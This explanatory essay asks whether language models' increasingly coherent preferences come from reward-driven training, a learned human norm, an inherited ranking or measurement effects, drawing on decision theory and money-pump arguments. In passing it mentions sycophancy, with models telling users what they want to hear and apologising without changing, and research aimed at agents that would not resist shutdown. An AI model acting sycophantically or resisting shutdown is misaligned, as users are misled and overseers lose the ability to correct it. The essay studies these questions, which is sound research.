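# Do language models learn coherence as a norm from human text?

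## What coherent preferences are and what could produce them in a language model

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers can ask such a model which of two outcomes it prefers, and repeat this with other pairs until they have thousands of answers to compare. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found that larger models contradict themselves less often than small ones, and that their choices look more like those of an agent with one fixed ranking of outcomes. Researchers disagree about why, and some doubt that the consistency is as great as it looks.

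Models may have picked up from human writing the idea that contradicting oneself is a mistake. People accuse politicians of it and teach students to avoid it. But a model could also give consistent answers because training penalised inconsistent ones, because it copied a ranking that most people share, or because of how researchers score the answers. The cause matters because it could affect how long the consistency lasts. A rewarded habit will presumably last as long as the reward does, while a reflective agent could examine a norm and perhaps drop it.

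### Preferences, rankings and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. If Ann prefers tea to coffee, that is a fact about Ann. Tea need not be better, and she need not like either drink much. For a language model, the word can mean just that the model picks X most of the time when the choice is between X and Y.

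Stated preferences are what a chooser says it prefers when asked, and revealed preferences are what its actions show. Mazeika and colleagues mainly studied stated preferences. They described two states of the world to a model, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. This method is called forced-choice elicitation. One experiment in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead measured revealed preferences by having models choose which of two questions to answer.

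Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If neither is true, the chooser's preferences have a gap, which is easy to confuse with indifference. In an example from the behavioural economics text *Rationality*, someone who is indifferent between two holiday destinations can flip a coin and be equally satisfied with either result, but someone who is torn between them cannot. Some gaps close once a person learns more or thinks longer. Others may never close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot decide whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda as a species. A forced-choice question makes a model choose an option even if it has a gap, so researchers can only infer the gap from answers that change when they reword the question or swap the order of the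 options.

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If she prefers C to A instead, her preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. Fairly sensible people can form cycles when they compare options two at a time. Suppose a buyer is looking at three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other colours seem equal to her. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Each judgement is reasonable, but together they form a cycle. A language model that answers thousands of separate questions about pairs could form cycles in the same way, since a different feature may decide each pair.

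Preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive. When the set of options is finite, one can then assign a number to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number. This assignment is called a utility function. Only the order of the numbers matters, so for someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom, 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 7 and 1.

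The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter when outcomes depend on chance. This person might have to choose between a pineapple slice for certain and a coin flip between onion and mushroom. If pineapple has a utility of 2 and the other two have utilities of 3 and 1, the coin flip averages 2, exactly as good as pineapple. If pineapple has a utility of 7 and the other two have 100 and 1, the coin flip averages 50.5 and is much better than pineapple. This average is the gamble's expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An agent whose preferences over gambles always match their expected utilities is an expected utility maximiser.

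Ranking gambles by expected utility requires more than completeness and transitivity. Someone who judges every gamble by its worst possible outcome can rank all gambles without cycles, but no assignment of utilities to outcomes would produce the same ranking by expected utility. Coherent preferences over gambles must therefore also satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory.

### A money pump, one penny at a time

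The usual argument against cyclic preferences is that they cost money. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay written for the website Arbital, gives the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose he has a dollar and is about to receive a mushroom slice. The seller offers him pineapple instead for one penny, and he accepts because he prefers pineapple. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and he accepts each time. He now has the slice he started with and 99 cents. If the seller keeps repeating these offers, the diner will have spent the whole dollar after a hundred rounds.

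A money pump is a series of trades like this one, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. The essay calls the diner's behaviour a dominated strategy because he would have done strictly better by keeping the mushroom slice and the penny. No utility function can describe his preferences either. It would have to give onion a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion, which would make onion's number higher than itself.

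Inconsistent exchange rates cause the same kind of loss. In another of the essay's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the money pump assumes that the chooser can combine the options with money and that, whatever trades she has already made, there is always some sum she would pay for the next swap. A diner who stops paying after the first penny keeps his cyclic preferences and loses very little. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses money pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, and it defines them strictly. The victim must be otherwise rational, must know in advance what decision problem it faces, and must still end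 up paying for something it could have kept for free. Whether any of this shows that AI agents must become coherent is a separate, contested question.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't determine which preferences to have. Three toppings can be ranked in six strict orders, and any of them would prevent the loss. So if many models turn out to have similar rankings, the threat of being money-pumped cannot be the whole reason.

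### How a language model is made

Training begins with a network whose parameters are random. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers then pretrain the network on large collections of text, and it learns to predict each piece of text from the pieces before it. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of writing but does not yet suit most practical uses.

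Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers first train it on demonstrations, which are examples of instructions with good responses. Annotators then compare responses and mark the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the last step, in which the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from a reference version of the model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so post-training tends to adjust what the model already does.

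Reinforcement learning can also work without human judges when a program can check the result, for instance by testing whether a piece of code passes its tests. Wasteful choices could reduce a model's reward most directly at this stage. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, notes that reinforcement learning reshapes the attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt it never makes. So if a model's choices become more consistent through training on rewarded tasks, some of them must have been consistent before that training.

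Human feedback combines learning from text with learning from results, so the two don't correspond exactly to pretraining and reinforcement learning. When an annotator marks down an answer because it contradicts itself, the annotator is applying a human norm, and the rating also serves as a reward.

### Regularities and norms

A shopper who always buys the cheapest item on the shelf will never make choices that form a cycle, even if she has never thought about consistency. Her coherence is just a regularity in her choices. It would be a norm if she treated inconsistency as an error and corrected it when she found it.

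The philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart used this distinction to separate social rules from habits. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan, 2021) illustrates it with pedestrians. Most people walk across the street rather than skip, and most people cross at a crosswalk. Someone who skips is merely unusual, but many people think someone who jaywalks has done something impermissible. Hart called this evaluative attitude the internal point of view. *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (Shapiro, 2006) lists how people who accept a rule show this attitude: they conform to the rule, criticise those who break it, regard such criticism as legitimate, and speak of what one "ought" to do.

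Conforming to a norm is weak evidence of accepting it. Shapiro recalls Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid punishment and accepts none of it. A model that avoids preference cycles only because they once lowered its reward would resemble him. A model might also treat inconsistency as a mistake and still commit it constantly, as people do. Counting cycles therefore measures how coherent a model's preferences are, but gives almost no evidence of whether the model accepts coherence as a norm.

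Stronger evidence would come from pointing out a conflict among a model's answers. If the model holds a norm of consistency, it should correct itself, and the correction should carry over into later choices. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) warns that agents built on language models may apologise and promise to change without changing what they do. It also mentions sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which training on human feedback can encourage. A sycophantic model might "correct" anything that a user complains about. One control would be to complain of a conflict that does not exist and see whether the model keeps its answers.

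A model with the norm should also criticise inconsistency in others, preferably without a hint from the user. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model that has read many reviews and debates can repeat such criticism as a stock phrase. Applying the norm to new cases is harder to do by imitation. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) bases a test on the idea that a model that prefers A to B should, unusual cases aside, also prefer an improved version of A to B. If the options are so odd that there is no human ranking to copy, passing the test would suggest that the model has learned something more general than a memorised order.

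People may object to preference cycles because they are bad tactics, not because a rule forbids them. Kaplan discusses a baseball example of this kind from Hart's critics. Fielders move closer to home when a weak player is at bat, and everyone thinks a fielder is wrong to stay back, but no rule seems to require him to move. Kaplan thinks Hart's theory survives this objection. We don't need to settle the dispute to answer the question about language models, because a model that treats a cycle as bad tactics still treats it as a mistake, and so has learned a norm in the sense that matters here.

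Anagnou and Salge define norms more strictly. For them, a norm exists only in a group whose members keep a pattern going by affecting what is at stake for one another, and different groups in similar conditions could settle on different patterns. Their main example is conformity. Some models abandon a correct answer when the prompt lists several other participants who all give the same wrong one. Humans acquired this tendency among people who could judge them, but the models learned it from text and no community of models has ever enforced it, so Anagnou and Salge call it an emulated regularity. Coherence learned from human writing would also be an emulated regularity. A single model could then take something like the attitude Hart describes towards its own contradictions, even if no norm in this stricter sense existed among models.

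### Four explanations

*Outcome-driven optimisation* is the view that coherence arises because training rewards good results and incoherent choices lead to worse ones. The argument behind it is that agents that do not act like expected utility maximisers are liable to pursue dominated strategies, and sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue such strategies, so sufficiently advanced agents will be coherent. *There are no coherence theorems* sets out and disputes this argument.

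If coherence were a *learned norm*, the model would have picked up from text the idea that inconsistency is a mistake to avoid or correct. It would then also show other signs of accepting that standard, above all by actually correcting a conflict when someone points it out.

The third candidate is an *inherited ranking*, in which the model copies a widely shared human ordering of outcomes that happens to be consistent, without learning coherence as a norm. Mazeika and colleagues suggest a similar origin, pretraining on overlapping data, for the related finding that larger models have similar utilities.

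If the pattern is a *measurement effect*, coherence only appears to grow, because larger models answer with less noise or because averaging hides inconsistency. Ajayi and colleagues add the worry that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed set of answers and need not extend to new cases.

Noise alone can make a model's answers cyclic even when its preferences are transitive. Suppose a model has a transitive ranking of three outcomes, and each of its three pairwise answers matches that ranking with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the answers form a cycle is p(1 − p), which is 25 per cent if the model is guessing (p = 0.5), 9 per cent at p = 0.9, and about 1 per cent at p = 0.99. Cycles can therefore become rarer because the model reports its ranking more reliably, without any change in the ranking itself.

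All four explanations can be true together. Pretraining might produce a ranking and a mild tendency to avoid contradiction, annotators might strengthen that tendency, rewarded tasks might make the answers steadier, and averaging might hide any remaining inconsistency. Evidence for one explanation seldom rules out another. For example, finding very few preference cycles in a base model would show that coherence does not need rewarded tasks, but not how much those tasks add.

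## Theory: does training on outcomes push a model towards coherence?

AI safety researchers were arguing that capable agents would become coherent long before anyone measured a language model's preferences. Their argument has three steps:

1. If an agent's preferences are not coherent, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will avoid dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will have coherent preferences and will act as if they maximise expected utility.

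In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales traces the argument to papers by Steve Omohundro from 2007 and 2008 and to later essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Omohundro's equivalent of the pizza example, a traveller with cyclic preferences among three cities wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* applies the same reasoning to trade-offs. It describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who has a fixed budget and cares only about how many lives he saves. Suppose Robert pays $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. He could have saved more lives with less money. To rule out every such mistake, he must spend as if he put one price on a life, at least when each purchase is small compared with his budget. If someone trained Robert by scoring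 him on lives saved, his spending would drift towards a single price even if he never thought of one.

According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the standard assumption in AI safety work is now that instrumentally rational agents maximise expected utility. An agent is instrumentally rational if it chooses good means to its goals, whatever those goals are.

### Thornley's reply: gaps in preferences need not cost anything

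*There are no coherence theorems*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, rejects the claim that incoherent agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies. Defenders of the claim often say that mathematicians have proved it, but Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none proves it.

The best known of these theorems, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, shows that an agent's choices among gambles fit expected utility maximisation if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that someone who prefers X to Y must still prefer X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead. Continuity means that if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. The theorem is not about dominated strategies, so it gives no reason to think that an agent who breaks an axiom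 will lose anything. The same is true of the similar theorems of Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey.

Dutch book arguments predict guaranteed losses for agents whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it links avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

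The remaining arguments are money pumps, which rest on assumptions about how an agent chooses. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so Thornley concentrates on that axiom.

Suppose a collector has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, her preferences have a gap. Wang (2025) calls this the small improvement test in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*.

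Now let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The collector prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between B and each of them. She can take A at once, or give it up for a later choice between A-minus and B. Her preferences allow her to give up A, because she doesn't prefer A to B, and then to take A-minus, because she doesn't prefer B to A-minus. If she does this, she ends up with the egg alone when she could have had the egg and the dollar, even though she knew all the offers in advance.

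Thornley answers that her preferences permit this mistake but do not force it. She can follow the rule of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, the rule excludes A-minus, so she takes the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, since she has no preference between the album and the egg.

The rule never makes her choose something she likes less, as long as she has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers and can reason backwards from them. Suppose she gives up A and then faces a choice between B and C, where she prefers A to B and B to C. The rule excludes B and leaves her with C. But by transitivity she also prefers A to C, so both later options are worse than A, and she would have foreseen this and taken A at the start. Under the same conditions, the rule protects her from every money pump for completeness,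 even though no utility function represents her preferences.

Real agents seldom know all the offers they will get. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* imagines a woman who turns down her first suitor, finds every later one worse, and must refuse them all under the rule. Bales suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave, but he does not develop the point.

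The rule does not help an agent with cyclic preferences, because it relies on strict preferences being transitive. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models are less prone to cycles and also more decisive, which they interpret as a form of emerging completeness. If Thornley is right, a need to avoid exploitation might explain why larger models have fewer cycles, but it would not explain why they are more decisive.

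*Let's look for coherence theorems* also gives a counterexample in which the preferences are complete and transitive. A player can pass and get nothing, or name a whole number. She loses if she names a hidden number and wins if she names any other. Passing is not dominated, because any number she names might be the hidden one. But passing never maximises expected utility. Let passing have utility 0, winning w and losing −l. If a number has probability p of being the hidden one, naming it has an expected utility of w − p(w + l), which is positive whenever p is below w/(w + l). Since there are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities sum to 1, some number must have a probability below this threshold.

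So the general claim is false, but the counterexample requires a game with no limit on its length. The essay leaves open whether the claim holds when the number of turns has a fixed maximum. Language models train on tasks of limited length, so the counterexample does not show whether the claim holds for them.

### Shah's objection and Grace's answer

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that we would learn very little from the conclusion even if it were true, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot actually does in each situation, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else.

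Apparent money pumps can be explained in the same way. In Bales's example, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent's preferences can still be coherent if it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where they started without having been exploited.

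Forced-choice experiments avoid this problem because the researchers fix the list of outcomes and try to fit one number to each, which is impossible when the model's preferences form a cycle. The decline in cycles is therefore a real finding. But the coherence argument predicts this decline only if the model cares about outcomes as the researchers describe them, and Shah argues that rationality alone doesn't guarantee that.

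Training on outcomes might push a model towards coherence. If reward depends on where an episode ends, with a penalty for every step, an agent that prefers going round in circles will get less reward, and training will tend to remove that preference.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace replies to Shah that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it. Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than he had for $5. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the program likes agreeing with salespeople. But if it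 wants the user to have a good membership and to keep his money, it is failing by its own standards, and there is an incentive to change it.

Grace describes three ways an incentive for coherence could take effect: the agent might reform itself, its makers or a selection process might favour coherence, or coherent agents might outcompete others. She does not know how strong the pressure is. Humans have not become coherent despite having had hundreds of thousands of years to do so.

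AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect its incoherence, face a large enough risk of loss from it, want to become coherent because of that risk, and be able to alter its preferences. Training can make most of these conditions unnecessary, because it changes a model's parameters whether or not the model has detected its incoherence. But the losses from incoherence must still reduce the reward.

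### Would capable systems avoid exploitation?

Bales accepts that optimisation makes systems more competent but doubts that it makes them fully immune to exploitation. He points to company boards, which face fierce competition and often decide by majority vote. A board's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's are transitive. On a three-member board, for example, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X. Boards still use majority voting, presumably because the cycles rarely do them much harm or because voting has other advantages.

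He thinks immunity is worth less than it seems. To exploit a cycle, someone has to know about it, want to use it and control the goods involved. A fraudster can lie instead, and coherent preferences don't protect against lies. Making an AI's preferences consistent also takes effort that could have gone into, for instance, improving its understanding of the stock market. And exact expected utility maximisation is computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world.

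Violating a coherence axiom doesn't always lead to a guaranteed loss, either. Bales notes that nobody has found a money pump that works against agents that violate continuity. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a risk, however small, which looks odd, but the payment does remove the risk.

He ends up with a weaker claim, that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems closer to expected utility maximisation than they would otherwise be. He expects this mainly in situations they are likely to meet, and especially where exploitation is a serious risk. He adds in a note that, for systems built with current machine learning, these may be situations similar to the training environment. The coherence argument therefore has to be checked against what language models are trained on.

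### Which training signals could penalise a cycle?

In pretraining, a model's loss on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss over all the words. No part of this average compares what the model would choose in one document with what it would choose in another.

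A model may even need to predict a cycle of preferences to reach the lowest loss. If a body of text consists only of answers from Alice, Bob and Carol, in equal numbers, the best possible predictor gives X a two-thirds chance of being chosen over Y, Y a two-thirds chance over Z, and Z a two-thirds chance over X. Making these predictions transitive would raise the loss. The same problem arises with individuals, who often choose intransitively while fully agreeing that preferences should be transitive, according to *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025), and an AI that imitates their choices would copy the lapses. Next-word loss discourages contradiction only where human writers would have avoided it, and it does not depend on the consequences of a choice.

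Training on human feedback need not make a model's preferences between outcomes coherent, though it looks more promising because the reward model gives every response a score. Wang argues that a single reward function presupposes completeness, since it makes all the options comparable. Here the options are responses, and a ranking of responses need not produce a ranking of the outcomes they mention. Because the score depends on the prompt, a reward model can favour X in answer to "X or Y?", Y in answer to "Y or Z?" and Z in answer to "Z or X?". A language model trained on these scores would learn the cycle. An annotator could penalise the conflict only if the answers appeared together. Wang also cautions that the analysis does not carry over directly to language models, because a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is not really choosing a holiday.

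Developers might not want a model to have complete preferences. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents to prefer one course of events to another only when both are the same length, in the hope that such agents would not resist being shut down.

The coherence argument fits rewarded tasks best. Suppose a coding agent replaces software library P with Q, Q with R, and R with P within one task. If the task has a time limit, or each step reduces the reward, the agent ends up worse off for going in a circle, much as the pizza buyer did, and training makes the swaps less likely.

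Training can also discourage a cycle when each episode contains only one choice. Suppose each episode offers two of the three libraries, and that P earns a reward of 3, Q earns 2 and R earns 1. Over one episode with each pair, an agent with the same cycle, choosing Q over P, R over Q and P over R, gives up 2 points of reward. An agent that consistently ranks R above Q above P gives up 4, so the coherent agent is penalised more than the incoherent one. Training pushes both agents towards ranking P above Q above R because that ranking earns the most reward, and transitive choices follow from it. If all three libraries earned the same reward, an agent with a cycle would lose no reward in these single-choice episodes, so training would not push it to change.

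Hardly any training episode lets a model act on a preference between, say, having a pet parrot and seeing AI systems gain property rights, so the model loses little or no reward if preferences like this one form a cycle. Training on outcomes can push such preferences towards coherence only if the model generalises from choices that did affect its reward.

### Could coherence generalise beyond the rewarded choices?

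Training on outcomes can push very small agents towards coherence. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to walk through mazes to an object of a given shape and colour. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Some agents trained on one goal and others on two in succession. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 runs per pair. The objects included a colour and shapes that the agents had never seen.

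Training had not required the agents to rank these objects. To test whether they did so anyway, Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three-quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object an agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. If the agents had chosen at random, around 50 per cent would have been correct.

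This is good evidence that training on rewards can produce coherent preferences over choices that were never rewarded. It is weaker evidence for the coherence argument, because no agent had lost reward by choosing inconsistently between two goals. The agents' preferences followed features of their training goals, usually shape more than colour. If an agent adds up how much it values an object's shape and colour, it will rank the objects without cycles. The buyer of Christmas ornaments formed a cycle because she based each comparison on a different ball. An agent trained to imitate good routes through the mazes, without any reward, might also have learned to add up features.

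Mazes with coloured shapes are also much closer to one another than a programming task is to a question about parrots. The best argument that coherence would generalise that far relies on the variety of tasks a language model trains on. In many of them, a model loses reward if it undoes its own work or trades time against accuracy at inconsistent rates. It could learn a separate habit for each task, or it could learn a general procedure of estimating the value of every option on a common scale and taking the best. With enough different tasks, the model should end up with the general procedure, because it also works on tasks the model has not seen. If the model then used it to answer questions about parrots, its answers would be transitive, since comparisons between fixed numbers always are. And if larger models find general procedures more easily, coherence would grow with scale.

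A programming task supplies a goal, so the model can value a library by how likely it is to make the code work. That makes the model instrumentally rational, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that instrumental rationality is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. A question about parrots and property rights supplies no goal, so even a model with an excellent procedure for comparing values would have to get those values from somewhere else, most likely from human text. Task rewards might then make a model apply a ranking more consistently, but they would not have created the ranking.

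If coherence nevertheless comes mostly from task rewards, preference cycles should be common in base models and become much rarer after reinforcement learning, especially on long tasks with many trade-offs. Cycles should also be rarer among outcomes similar to those at stake in the tasks, such as saving time or getting code to run, than among unrelated outcomes, such as owning a parrot. Comparing models of different sizes cannot test either prediction, because larger models may differ from smaller ones in both their pretraining and their later training.

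## Theory: what learning to predict human text should produce

If a model's ranking of outcomes comes from human text, the consistency of that ranking may come from there too. Human text includes claims that people ought to be consistent, records of inconsistent choices, and agreement about how to rank many outcomes. A model that predicts this text well should learn all three, but it isn't obvious which will show in its own choices.

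### Norms people state and choices people make

Logic teachers explain that contradictory claims cannot all be true, columnists quote politicians' old speeches against them, and decision theorists write about money pumps. A model has to detect contradictions to predict such writing well. Suppose a senator praises free trade in a debate and calls for tariffs ten minutes later. Her opponent will probably point this out, and a model that fails to detect the conflict will assign too low a probability to his reply. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to recognise inconsistency, and to criticise it where a human speaker would.

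But the model also has to predict what people choose, and people sometimes choose in cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to produce such cycles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. Each later gamble offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before, ending with an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky showed the chances as sectors of a disc so that nobody could calculate exact expected values. He expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the last gamble over the first because of its better chance.

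Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates, kept the eight who seemed most likely to choose in cycles, and had each of them compare every pair of gambles in a list 20 times. One student chose each gamble over the next one in the list between 75 and 85 per cent of the time, but chose the last over the first 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight showed cycles in their majority choices. When Tversky interviewed the students afterwards, most said that people's preferences are transitive and ought to be, and some found it hard to believe what they had done.

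A model would learn the cycles if it were trained only on these students' choices, and the norm if it were trained only on the interviews. A model trained on both could explain transitivity when the prompt looked like an interview and violate it when the prompt looked like a choice between gambles.

People's choices may be more transitive than Tversky's results suggest. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalysed his data on the assumption that a person's ranking can change from one moment to the next but never contains a cycle. Only one of the eight students departed significantly from this pattern. When they repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, again only one did. Birnbaum (2021), using a design meant to produce cycles, found significant evidence that 7 of 22 participants had intransitive preferences at least part of the time.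 So a model trained on human choices would learn mostly from preferences that shift but remain transitive, and from some that are cyclic.

Models seem to expect people to be more consistent than they really are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) compared models' predictions with a large dataset of human decisions and found that the models overestimated how rationally people choose. People also tend to expect one another to choose rationally. Perhaps people write more about sensible choices than careless ones, and remove contradictions before they publish. But GPT-4o, one of the models tested, had also been through post-training, which could have had the same effect.

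Evidence on models' own choices is mixed. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes their behaviour in psychological decision tasks as consistent, outcome-driven and not a copy of human decision-making. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models experiments designed to reveal human biases. They found that larger and more advanced models often answered rationally when the task concerned beliefs, but that their answers became more human-like when it concerned preferences. If better prediction simply meant absorbing the norm of rationality, both kinds of answer should have become more rational.

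### Pooling many authors

Inconsistency can also arise when every author is consistent, as it did with Alice, Bob and Carol. Suppose the training text comes from three equally common authors who rank three outcomes ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. The best predictor gives a probability of 2/3 to preferring A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it always gives the more probable answer, its preferences form a cycle that none of the authors has.

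If the model instead samples each answer according to its probability, three separate answers will form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. Pure guessing produces a cycle only a quarter of the time.

A single author can also produce this cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the meeting place nearest to her classroom. Her choices over the term form the cycle.

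The strength of such a cycle is limited because anyone with a transitive ranking agrees with at most two of its three preferences. The shares of authors who hold each preference therefore add up to at most 2, an average of two thirds. If a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A 90 per cent of the time each, disagreement among consistent authors could not fully explain it.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the authors rank the outcomes A, then B, then C. Whatever the others think, at least 80 per cent prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so the model's most probable answers are transitive. This doesn't require the model or the authors to have a norm of consistency. Any ranking held by more than half of the authors would have the same effect.

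People rank many outcomes the same way. For example, they prefer a cold to pneumonia and pneumonia to death. A model that predicts what most people would say about these outcomes will inherit their ranking, and a larger model should predict it more accurately. Preference cycles would then become rarer with scale, at least for outcomes that people agree about. Where different authors' rankings combine into a cycle, a better predictor would reproduce the cycle more faithfully.

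Randomly drawn answers can form cycles even when most authors agree. If the other 20 per cent of authors hold the reverse ranking, CBA, a perfect predictor's answers will form a cycle in 16 per cent of cases. The rate can fall further if researchers count only the model's most frequent answer to each question, or if post-training raises the probability of the majority's answer above its share in the text.

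Base models' answers are compatible with pooling. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten Llama models a set of gambles that included Tversky's. The base models' answers fitted a mixture of transitive rankings, and the few violations all came from models with post-training. But the base models could have passed this test without having any rankings. A model that always picked the first gamble would score exactly 50 per cent on every pair once the researchers combined the two orders of presentation, and that also fits a mixture of transitive rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, have since looked for several rankings inside single models, and suggest that training on millions of authors could have produced them.

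### Goldstein's argument that word prediction cannot be fully rational

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that choosing words by their probability cannot in general produce coherent answers, even when the probabilities themselves are coherent. He thinks this problem is more fundamental than disagreement among authors.

Let A be the claim that the Greens will win an election and B the claim that the Liberals will win it, so that A and B cannot both be true. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 for B, and 0.8 for "A or B". These probabilities are coherent, because 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8. But if the model answers greedily, always giving the most probable answer, its answers will be inconsistent, because it will answer "no" for A and for B but "yes" for "A or B".

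Some philosophers would accept this, since they think a speaker may give her best guess on each question. Goldstein replies that the same problem affects actions, where it is harder to excuse. Suppose the model has to name prices for bets that pay $100. It gives a probability of 0.4 to the view that A is 30 per cent likely and B 40 per cent, 0.3 to the view that they are 10 and 20 per cent likely, and 0.3 to the view that they are 20 and 10 per cent likely. Its most probable price is $30 for a bet on A and $40 for a bet on B. Its most probable price for a bet on "A or B" is also $30, because the last two views both imply that price and have a combined probability of 0.6.

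The model will therefore buy the separate bets for $70 and sell the combined one for $30. It must pay out on the combined bet whatever it wins on the separate ones, so it is certain to lose $40. A person with the same uncertainty would average the three views and name prices of $21 and $25 for the separate bets and $46 for the combined one, which is their sum. The model loses money because it picks the most likely answer to each question instead of averaging.

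For preferences, Goldstein imagines a model that gives the ranking ABC a probability of 0.4 and gives BCA, CAB and CBA 0.2 each. The probability that A ranks above B is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the probabilities that B ranks above C and that C ranks above A are also 0.6. A greedy model therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and it would pay a little for each swap.

The argument assumes that the model's probabilities respect what sentences mean, so that its answer about "A or B" fits its answers about A and about B. Goldstein calls this semantic coherence. The argument also assumes that the model is uncertain about likelihoods and preferences. He defends both assumptions on the grounds that they help the model predict text accurately. People who accept A usually also accept "A or B", so a model whose probabilities didn't reflect this would predict their writing less accurately.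 People's statements about preferences vary as much as their statements about anything else, so a model that put all its probability on one answer would often be wrong.

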